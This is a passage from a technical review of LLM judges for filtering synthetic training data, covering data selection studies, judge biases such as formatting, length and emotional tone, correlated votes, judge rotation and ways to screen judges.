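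Those models are long out of date, and Alpaca contained many wrong or irrelevant responses. Filtering can't help as much when a current generator makes fewer such errors.

### DataMan

In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied rubric scores to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text. People wrote most of that text, so the results apply only indirectly to synthetic data.

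The researchers collected documents that were unusually easy or hard for a language model to predict, and had GPT-4 explain why. They derived 13 criteria from the explanations, including coherence, creativity and originality, and added an overall score. GPT-4 then rated 35,700 documents from 1 to 5 on all 14, which cost $13,858. They trained DataMan, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to reproduce these ratings, and used it to score a collection of 447 billion tokens.

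They then selected 30 billion tokens in different ways and trained a new 1.3-billion-parameter student on each selection. The table shows average scores on ten tasks with right answers. QuRating, an earlier method, learned its scores from pairwise comparisons by a language model.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 44.9 |
| Random, with 50% more text | 46.8 |
| QuRating, educational value | 46.7 |
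| DataMan, coherence | 48.3 |
| DataMan, overall score of 5 | 49.1 |
| DataMan, overall score of 3 | 44.6 |
| DataMan, overall score of 1 | 38.4 |

Selecting for coherence beat random selection by 3.4 points, but selecting for other criteria worked about as well. The averages for the 13 criteria ranged from 46.9 to 48.7, probably because texts that do well on one tend to do well on others. Texts with an overall score of 1 trained a worse student than the highest-scoring texts did, which suggests that the scores are related to usefulness.

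The size of the improvement is harder to explain. In the two web-crawl collections, about four fifths of the documents had an overall score of 4 or 5, so the random sample must have been mostly such texts. Yet the model trained on it did 3.0 points worse than the one trained on texts scoring 4, and 4.2 points worse than the one trained on texts scoring 5. Perhaps the lower-scoring fifth does a lot of harm. Differences between training runs could also contribute, as could the mix of subjects, which DataMan's method balances and most of the competing methods don't.

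The paper also reports that GPT-4's ratings agreed with the majority ratings of five people more than 95% of the time, but this was on only 20 documents. Another group had sorted these in advance into ten good documents and ten bad ones, so that the difference in quality would be obvious. The figure is therefore weak evidence of agreement on ordinary documents, and it doesn't measure DataMan's own accuracy. On its own test data, which treated GPT-4's scores as correct, DataMan gave the correct overall score 81.3% of the time.

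In a separate evaluation, GPT-4o preferred the student trained on texts with an overall score of 5 over the QuRating student in 78.5% of comparisons. The results on the ten tasks are better evidence, because GPT-4o is related to the model whose ratings DataMan learned to reproduce.

### Random selection and other rivals

Xia and colleagues compared random samples with samples of the same size chosen by six methods. They drew the samples from two pools, one with more than a million examples and the other with about 440,000. None of the methods was significantly better than random selection for either base model, Llama 3 8B or Qwen2-7B.

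The study left out methods that use an outside judge because the researchers considered them too expensive for pools this large. The closest method it tested was SelectIT, which has the base model rate each example from 1 to 5 under several differently worded prompts. Llama 3 trained on SelectIT's selection from the larger pool averaged 51.8, near the bottom of the range for random samples.

The methods may still be better than chance despite the lack of significance, because each had only six benchmark scores, too few to detect a small advantage. But training on the whole pool beat all six selections in three of the study's four combinations of pool and model, and matched the best selection in the fourth, which gives developers another reason to hesitate before filtering heavily.

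Some selection methods can clearly beat random selection, however. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of selecting 10,000 examples from a pool of 5.8 million for each of seven tasks. A method called RDS+ averaged 50.5, compared with 40.7 for random selection and 35.8 for a method based on how difficult each instruction is. RDS+ picks the examples that produce internal activations in the model most similar to those produced by a few dozen or a few hundred examples of the target task.

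RDS+ had an advantage over random selection because it used information about the target task. It also measures relevance rather than quality, and none of the methods in the study used a rubric. A developer with a few hundred real support conversations could use them to select relevant synthetic dialogues, perhaps after a judge has removed the clearly bad ones.

*When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) tested selection by a judge more directly. Qwen2.5-14B wrote labelled examples in four African languages for sorting news by topic and short texts by sentiment. A larger Qwen2.5 model judged whether the labels were correct and rated the texts' quality. Five methods then each chose 64 examples from the same pool, and the researchers trained a small classifier on each selection plus 64 existing examples.

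The classifier's score in the table is macro-F1, the average F1 across labels.

| Selection method | Labels the judge accepted | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|
| First 64 examples | 76.7% | 0.167 |
| Highest quality ratings | 89.0% | 0.202 |
| Quality, complexity and variety | 86.9% | 0.128 |
| CoSDA-EQ (filter, then random choice) | 83.6% | 0.133 |
| CoSDA-V2 (filter, then ranking) | 90.4% | 0.163 |

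CoSDA-V2 chose the examples with the most accurate labels, according to the judge, but its classifier did no better than one trained on the first 64 examples. Across the eight combinations of task and language, the rank correlation between judged accuracy and the classifier's score averaged 0.04. The correlation was positive in four combinations and negative in the other four.

This is weaker evidence against selecting by score than it looks, because the classifiers had barely learned their tasks. With three equally common labels, a classifier that always gave the same label would score 0.167. Rankings among such weak classifiers are mostly noise, especially with one training run each. The data rated highest for quality produced the best average, but that lead could also be due to chance.

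### Correcting scores before selection

If errors in the scores are part of the problem, a developer could try to correct them before selecting data. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the task is to write a sentence about a canoe, a lake and rising. GPT-4 gave the response a 5, while a person gave it a 3 because it lacked detail.

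Pang and colleagues estimate how often a judge makes such errors without collecting human ratings. Their method assumes that texts with very similar meanings deserve the same score:

1. A judge scores every example from 0 to 5.
2. A program finds each example's two nearest neighbours in meaning. If their scores often differ, the judge must often be wrong.
3. From these disagreements, the program estimates how likely the judge is to give each score to an example that deserves another.
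4. It calculates how many scores at each level are probably wrong, then replaces those that disagree most with their neighbours' scores.
5. It ranks the examples by corrected score. Among equal scores, it prefers examples that are unlike their neighbours, which adds variety.

The fourth step uses this formula:

share of wrong scores at level *i* = 1 − (*t* × *p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the share of all examples that deserve score *i*, *t* is the share of those examples that the judge scores correctly, and *q* is the share of all examples that received score *i*. Suppose 6% of examples deserve a 5, the judge gives a 5 to 80% of them, and 10% of all examples received a 5. Then the share of 5s that are wrong is 1 − (0.8 × 0.06 / 0.10) = 0.52, or about half.

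The researchers selected 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. The table shows averages on five benchmarks with three judges.

| Selection method | Llama 3.1 8B as judge | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Mistral 7B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores, as in AlpaGasus | 58.1 | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| DEITA | 56.6 | 59.7 | 59.7 |
| Pang and colleagues, uncorrected | 59.2 | 60.2 | 60.7 |
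| Pang and colleagues, corrected | 60.2 | 61.4 | 61.1 |

Training on the highest-scored data beat training on randomly selected data by only 0.7 to 1.3 points. Random selection averaged 57.4 across three samples, and the full pool scored 57.7. This is one of the better tests of selection by score, because the random samples were as large as the selected ones and the benchmarks have right answers.

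The correction added another 0.4 to 1.2 points, but the evidence for this gain is weaker. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, 1.1 of the 1.2 points came from school mathematics, where the score rose from 62.0 to 67.5. The mathematics scores are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a test of 200 questions. On a test of that size, the rise would be 11 questions, which could easily be chance.

Variety seems to have helped at least as much as correction. The uncorrected version selects unusual examples first among those with equal scores, and it beat simply selecting the highest-scoring examples by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

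The correction may also work less well for naturalness. Two dialogues about the same late parcel can be close neighbours even if one is lively and the other stilted, so the method might change two accurate scores. It also can't find an error that neighbours share. If the judge overrates every reply that opens with the same sympathetic formula, the neighbours' scores will agree and the method will miss the error.

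### What a fixed budget buys

Even imperfect ratings may be worth buying if they are cheap enough. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic preference pairs that cost the same. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic conversations, each with two candidate answers. Qwen3-32B then chose the better answer by majority over 32 votes, with the order randomised. The judge labelled pairs and didn't filter texts by score.

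The researchers estimate that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30. Their synthetic pairs cost about one cent each for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. Judging accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data, largely because the judge voted many times.

The researchers trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each kind of data. Another judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained models' answers with reference answers. At every shared budget, from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data on helpfulness. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. For Olmo 3 7B, the win rate fell from 88% at $400 to 79% at $1,000.

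Results with human data improved more slowly but kept improving. At $13,000 of human data, the best human source overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three base models. Human data never overtook synthetic data on summaries, where Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reached 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data.

Qwen3-32B's individual votes matched its majority vote 91.9% of the time on helpfulness and 88.1% on summaries. Banerjee and colleagues warn that a self-consistent judge doesn't necessarily reflect human preferences, so they compared a judge with two people on 50 pairs of answers for each task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one person 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, and they agreed with each other 60%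 of the time.

But this check used gpt-oss-20b, the judge that evaluated the students. It doesn't show whether people would have agreed with Qwen3-32B's labels, which shaped the training data. The study also compares human data with synthetic data, rather than carefully judged pairs with randomly labelled ones. The students learned from the written answers as well as the labels, so it's unclear how much the labels contributed.

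### Loss of variety

Keeping only the highest-scoring examples can remove a disproportionate share of some kinds of useful text. AlpaGasus removed 82% of all examples but 88% of the programming examples, leaving 85 of 718 instead of the roughly 127 that would have remained at the overall rate. On one test set, the model trained on the filtered data matched or beat the model trained on the full data on 22 of 29 skills, but showed no advantage on the other seven, which included programming. Chen and colleagues conclude that training data should stay balanced across categories.

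The QuRating results in *DataMan* show a similar problem on a larger scale. Strict selection takes only the highest-scoring texts, while softer sampling makes them more likely to be included but still admits some lower-scoring ones. The table shows average scores on the ten tasks, followed by perplexity on ordinary held-out text (lower is better).

| Criterion | Tasks, strict | Tasks, softer | Perplexity, strict | Perplexity, softer |
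|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 | 14.4 | 10.7 |
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 | 15.0 | 10.7 |

The student trained on randomly selected data scored 44.9 on the tasks, with a perplexity of 10.7. Strict selection for writing style or expertise produced a worse student than random selection. All four strict selections also made the student much worse at predicting ordinary text, as would be expected if it had seen only a narrow range of such text. Strict selection with DataMan's own criteria did much less damage, perhaps because that method preserves the mix of subjects.

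A developer can also keep variety by selecting within groups. Xia and colleagues grouped examples by meaning and took the best-scoring ones from each group. This improved the results in six of eight combinations of method and base model, by up to 4.9 points. They conclude that variety matters more than quality in large, mixed pools. But even the selection that improved most stayed within the range of the random samples for the same model, so grouping seems to have undone the harm from selecting by score without making selection clearly better than random sampling.

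For customer-service data, the groups could be kinds of complaint. Keeping the best 30% of dialogues about each kind would prevent the filter from removing nearly all the angry or confusing dialogues. If every dialogue in a group is bad, the developer can exclude the worst with a minimum score and generate replacements.

### Dialogues selected for naturalness or empathy

None of these studies selected dialogues for naturalness or empathy, so they don't show whether a student trained on the highest-scoring ones would sound more natural or offer better support.

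*HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its pipeline produces instructions and answers about the humanities and social sciences from web documents. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored the documents on 12 criteria in three groups. A document needed a 5 for readability (which included coherence), at least a 4 for applicability (which included tone) and at least a 3 for "human touch" (which included emotionality). On just over 400 texts, the judge's ratings matched the majority of human raters 86% of the time.

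After filtering, the model polished the documents, wrote an instruction for each and wrote a new answer with access to the document. Training Qwen3-8B-Base on the results raised its average on two tests of emotional understanding from 25.1 to 51.3. Students trained on the same filtered documents, but with two simpler ways of turning them into training data, scored only 14.6 and 6.3, so the steps after filtering must explain much of the improvement. The main comparisons include no student trained on randomly chosen documents, so the filter may have contributed a lot or almost nothing.

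A developer could test an empathy filter fairly cheaply by training student models on different subsets of 20,000 synthetic support dialogues. One student would train on the 5,000 dialogues with the highest empathy scores, and several others on random samples of 5,000. Another would train on a random sample matched to the high-scoring dialogues in topic and length, to show whether the scores add anything beyond those two features. People could then describe their own problems to the students, without knowing which is which, and rate how well each one understood them.

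## What reduces a judge's errors?

Swapping the order of two texts, correcting for length and calibrating on similar comparisons each target one bias. Most judges have several biases, and a remedy for one can make another worse. Other remedies are meant to reduce many errors at once by changing the prompt, the number of judges or the judge itself.

### Changing the prompt

Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, using the same five judges as in the padding test, all now at least a year old. The bias tests use pairs of equally good answers, so the right verdict is a tie. In the position bias test, the two answers are identical. In the formatting bias test, they have the same content, but one is in plain prose and the other has headings, lists and bold type. As in the padding test, scores run from −1 to +1. A positive score means the judge favours the first answer or the formatted one.

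Position scores were at most 0.04, but this test is easy because a judge can see that the two answers are identical. Order mattered more when the answers differed. On 400 pairs from MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro declared 12 ties with a plain prompt. When Soumik ran both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, there were 54. When comparing answers by different models, judges showed no consistent preference for their own model family, though the answers may also have differed in quality.

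Formatting bias was the largest for every judge except Llama, whose padding score was slightly higher:

| Judge | Formatting score, all topics | Mathematics | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

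Some of this preference could be justified, because headings and lists may make a mathematical answer easier to read. To check, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure comes from only two people, who agreed on just 53% of the pairs, but the gap is large for most of these judges.

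A developer can remove a text's formatting before the judge rates it, but this would be a mistake when rating naturalness, because bold headings in a casual chat are one of the faults the judge should detect.

The next table shows how often, on average, the five judges matched the human verdict on MT-Bench and the correct answer on LLMBar.

| Way of running the judge | Calls per pair | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
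|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1 | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Both orders, conflict counts as a tie | 2 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Rubric with five criteria | 1 | 64.5% | 74.1% |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 1 | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| Reasoning, rubric and both orders | 2 | 68.2% | 70.9% |

Judging each pair in both orders reduced errors on MT-Bench but increased them on LLMBar, largely because of ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while most judges rarely called ties when given a plain prompt. In LLMBar, one answer in each pair is always better, so every tie is an error.

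Combining all three methods raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. Extra ties can't explain the gain, because Claude declared fewer of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 71.0% with the same combination. That is only six more pairs out of 400, so Flash probably isn't the better judge, but labelling 10,000 pairs with it would cost about $10, compared with $150 for Claude.

Reasoning by itself never lowered a judge's average on either benchmark, which makes it the safest choice for an untested judge. It also reduced formatting bias, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude. But the average padding score rose from 0.18 with the plain prompt to 0.30 with reasoning and 0.33 with the combination. A judge can therefore agree more with people while becoming more biased towards length, so a developer needs to measure both.

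### Why more votes help so little

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all err on the same texts, the majority vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Yang and colleagues measured where real judges fall between these extremes. They ran the same judge several times at temperature 0.7 and took the majority verdict. To predict the result, they used a beta-binomial model, which gives each pair of texts its own chance *q* of receiving a correct vote. An easy pair has a *q* near 1 and a misleading pair has one near 0. The average of *q* is the judge's accuracy, and its spread depends on the correlation between the votes' errors. With three votes,

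accuracy of the majority = 3 × average of q² − 2 × average of q³

Suppose the judge's accuracy is 0.8 and the majority of three votes decides each pair. Let *q* be the probability that a vote on a given pair is correct. If the errors are independent, *q* is 0.8 for every pair, and the majority's accuracy is 3 × 0.64 − 2 × 0.512 = 0.896. With an error correlation of 0.7, *q* is close to 0 or 1 for most pairs. The averages of *q*² and *q*³ become 0.752 and 0.7255, so the majority's accuracy is 3 × 0.752 − 2 × 0.7255 = 0.805. Five votes would raise it only to 0.807.

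The measured error correlations on LLMBar were 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Across all such juries on LLMBar, predictions from the model that accounted for correlated errors were typically off by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for predictions that assumed independent errors.

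Juries that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. All members received the same prompt, and models trained on similar text may share many weaknesses.

Debate had larger effects. When Qwen3-4B discussed its verdicts with the much stronger GLM-5.1, the pair reached an accuracy of 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 reached 90.0% by itself, so using it alone would have been simpler. The experiment also substituted a default answer for unreadable first verdicts and did not record how often this happened, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from replacing those defaults.

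### Rotating the judges

A panel can balance strict judges against lenient ones even when it doesn't catch more errors, but having every judge score every text is expensive. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose rotating the judges, so that the first scores one text, the second scores the next, and so on. Shuffling the texts first keeps any one judge from getting all the difficult ones.

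Rotating judges across items cancels out their average offsets from the panel. If three judges typically score 0.6 points above, 0.1 above and 0.7 below the panel's average, and each scores a third of the items, the offsets add up to zero. Rotation costs no more than using one judge throughout.

The researchers had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer the MT-Bench questions and judge all the answers. They then simulated smaller evaluations with five judge calls per question and checked how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice:

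| Allocation of five calls | Different winner |
|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27% |
| Rotation | 20% |

Rotation beats the full panel at this budget because it covers five different answers to each question instead of one. On MindEval, which rates simulated mental health conversations for qualities including empathy, a single judge picked a different winner from the panel in 20% of simulations, while all three multi-judge methods always matched it.

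These tests use the panel's own average as the standard, so they can't reveal a bias that all five judges share. Averaging also reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. If one of five judges scores its own text 0.5 points too high, the panel's average for that text is 0.1 points too high.

Rotating judges suits comparisons between generators or whole datasets, but it could make a filter with a fixed cut-off less consistent. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash's answers averaged 9.88 with Gemini as judge and 8.02 with Qwen 2.5 7B, so whether a text passed a cut-off of 9 would depend heavily on which judge scored it. Subtracting each judge's average score would correct this only partly, as described earlier.

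### Judges that don't write text

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested whether decision models, which return only probabilities, can replace LLM judges, and whether they make different mistakes.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three fast LLM judges on 5,003 rubric judgements that people had also made. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long. In the main runs, Jev did significantly worse than an LLM judge in four of 27 comparisons and significantly better in four. The Decider did significantly worse in five and significantly better in eight.

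The results were less favourable on one set of whole conversations. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the exact human score 56.9% of the time, Jev 48.6% and the Decider 41.1%. A developer who wants to filter dialogues with a decision model would therefore need to test it on dialogues, even if it does well on other kinds of data.

To see whether the two kinds of judge err on the same texts, the researchers took the 84 errors Jev was most confident about. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%.

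Some of these shared "errors" may be defensible. Several people had rated 72 of Jev's 84 items, and they disagreed on 62 of those. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all three LLM judges also gave lower scores on average than people did. The researchers suggest the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the rubrics, such as what counts as good enough for the top score. Adding examples of each score might help, but the study didn't test this.

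A decision model and an LLM judge share errors, which limits how much combining them can improve accuracy. Having the decision model score every text and pass only the uncertain cases to the LLM judge cut the cost by more than half on most of the datasets. But with fast LLM judges, it improved accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the uncertainty threshold with hindsight. Majority votes didn't significantly beat the most accurate judge either.

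Lukassen and colleagues tested their eight decision models for nine known biases in twelve tests. They added a cue that shouldn't matter, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer, and measured how many more verdicts changed than chance would explain, as in their swap test. Each model was biased in three to eight of the tests. The claim about what most people prefer changed 6 in 100 of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance. It changed 26 in 100 for the Decider and 27 in 100 for Clef, two decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B, so turning an LLM into a decision model can apparently add bias.

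Emotional tone had the strongest effect. When GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the better of two answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Current LLM judges were affected about as strongly. But the original answers differed mainly in clarity, and an emotional rewrite can make a mathematical explanation less clear. Humans didn't rate the rewritten answers, so it's unclear how much of the fall is bias. For synthetic support dialogues, where an angry customer should sound angry, a developer should check that the judge doesn't treat the emotion as a fault.

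The models' probabilities partly predict which verdicts will flip. Excluding two tests, 30% of verdicts flipped when the model's original confidence was below 60%, and 3% when it was above 90%. In the other two tests, emotional tone and invented citations added to the better answer flipped even confident verdicts.

The models' measured accuracy also depended on which answer had the citation. Typical accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The models were avoiding the answer with the citation, so if the researchers had put citations only on worse answers, this bias would have looked like good judgement.

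### Training a judge to ignore surface features

That problem also affects how to interpret the training method in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces a test of 12 biases, including those towards length, formatting, confident wording, flattery and emotional tone. For most of them, a model rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse one had the attractive feature. The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting.

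The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on preference pairs, some of which contained bad answers with these features. To isolate the effect of those examples, they trained another copy the same way without them.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained without bias examples | Trained with bias examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts that became wrong | 26.9% | 20.7% | 10.8% |
| Accuracy before the change | 71.8% | 73.1% | 72.1% |
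| Accuracy after the change | 61.4% | 64.9% | 77.4% |
| RewardBench | 68.3% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| JudgeBench | 37.1% | 53.4% | 49.7% |
| RMB | 59.3% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| RM-Bench | 45.8% | 61.8% | 59.3% |

The last four rows come from benchmarks outside the researchers' own test. Training helped on all four, but the copy trained without bias examples scored 0.7 to 3.7 points higher. The bias examples therefore made the judge more robust on the researchers' test but slightly less accurate elsewhere. Using more of them made this worse, and accuracy on RMB fell to 53.2% when there were as many bias examples as ordinary pairs.

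The trained judge's accuracy after the change is also suspicious, because it rose by more than five points when an unbiased judge's should stay about the same. Only about a fifth of its training pairs were bias examples, but in those that emphasised wording or tone, the bad answer always had the feature. The judge may have learned that confident or emotional wording signals poor quality. Adding these features to good answers would test this. Until someone does, such a judge is a risky choice for rating empathy, where emotional wording is often appropriate.

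Using a stronger model may be an easier remedy. Without special training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is long out of date, lost only 10.2% of its correct verdicts on the same test.

### Bias inside the judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in the activations of judges that score single answers from 1 to 10. They gave the judges the same answers with and without irrelevant cues, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found the answer unhelpful. Unfavourable cues lowered all seven judges' average scores, by 0.36 to 0.94 points, while most of the favourable cues had little effect.

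The difference between the activations with and without a cue gives a direction for that bias. Adding this direction to the activations for a clean answer changed the score as if the cue were present, and subtracting it from the activations for an answer with the cue returned the score close to its original value. Random changes of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect, which is good evidence that the direction influences the score.

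The study tested whether a simple calculation from Llama-3.1-8B's activations could predict when a cue would lower the score by at least a point. Given one answer whose score fell and one whose score didn't, the calculation ranked them correctly 82% of the time on three benchmarks that weren't used to find the directions. A language model that read only the text was correct 63% of the time.

A developer with an open-weight judge could use such a warning to send doubtful texts to a person. But the study used artificial cues whose locations the researchers knew, so the warning may work less well on ordinary synthetic data. Xu and colleagues present changing the activations as a way to establish cause, not as a remedy. The right strength of the change also varied widely between biases, so correcting a judge would require tuning the strength separately for each bias.

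### Choosing a judge without human scores

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* offers a procedure for developers who can't yet afford expert ratings. It narrows down the candidates in stages, using seven criteria and five judges for the dental hygiene coaching models described earlier:

1. Choose qualities that a rubric can define, and leave checkable facts to a program.
2. Look for missing scores, values off the scale, duplicated columns and criteria on which every text gets the same score.
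3. Compare each candidate with two commercial judges. A candidate passes if, on at least four criteria, its agreement with them can't be distinguished from their agreement with each other.
4. Check whether a judge favours its own model family or the source of the training data.
5. Check whether the preferred student model changes with the judge or the handling of the data.
6. Compare the remaining judges with experts who haven't seen the judges' scores.

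Two open-weight judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, matched the commercial judges by this standard on six of the seven criteria. No judge met the study's criterion for family bias. The checks also uncovered truncated responses, which could have made one student model look worse than it was.

The researchers proposed the expert stage but didn't carry it out, and they say that passing the other stages doesn't validate a judge. Suppose two judges pass the same 90 of 100 dialogues, and experts would reject 30 of those 90. The judges agree perfectly and may have no family bias, yet a third of the filtered data is bad. Decision models and LLM judges share errors, which suggests that this is a real danger.

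The rules can also be too easy to pass. With few texts, the uncertainty is so large that a clear difference between judges, or a family bias, may go undetected. If the two commercial judges barely agree with each other, a candidate judge can agree with them just as well and still be poor. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. One commercial judge flagged invented facts in the texts that no other judge flagged, and only an expert could say whether it was mistaken or the others had missed them.

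When experts become available, a developer filtering synthetic data should have them read some of the texts that every judge passed, as well as those on which the judges disagreed. Checking only the disagreements would miss bad texts that every judge passed.
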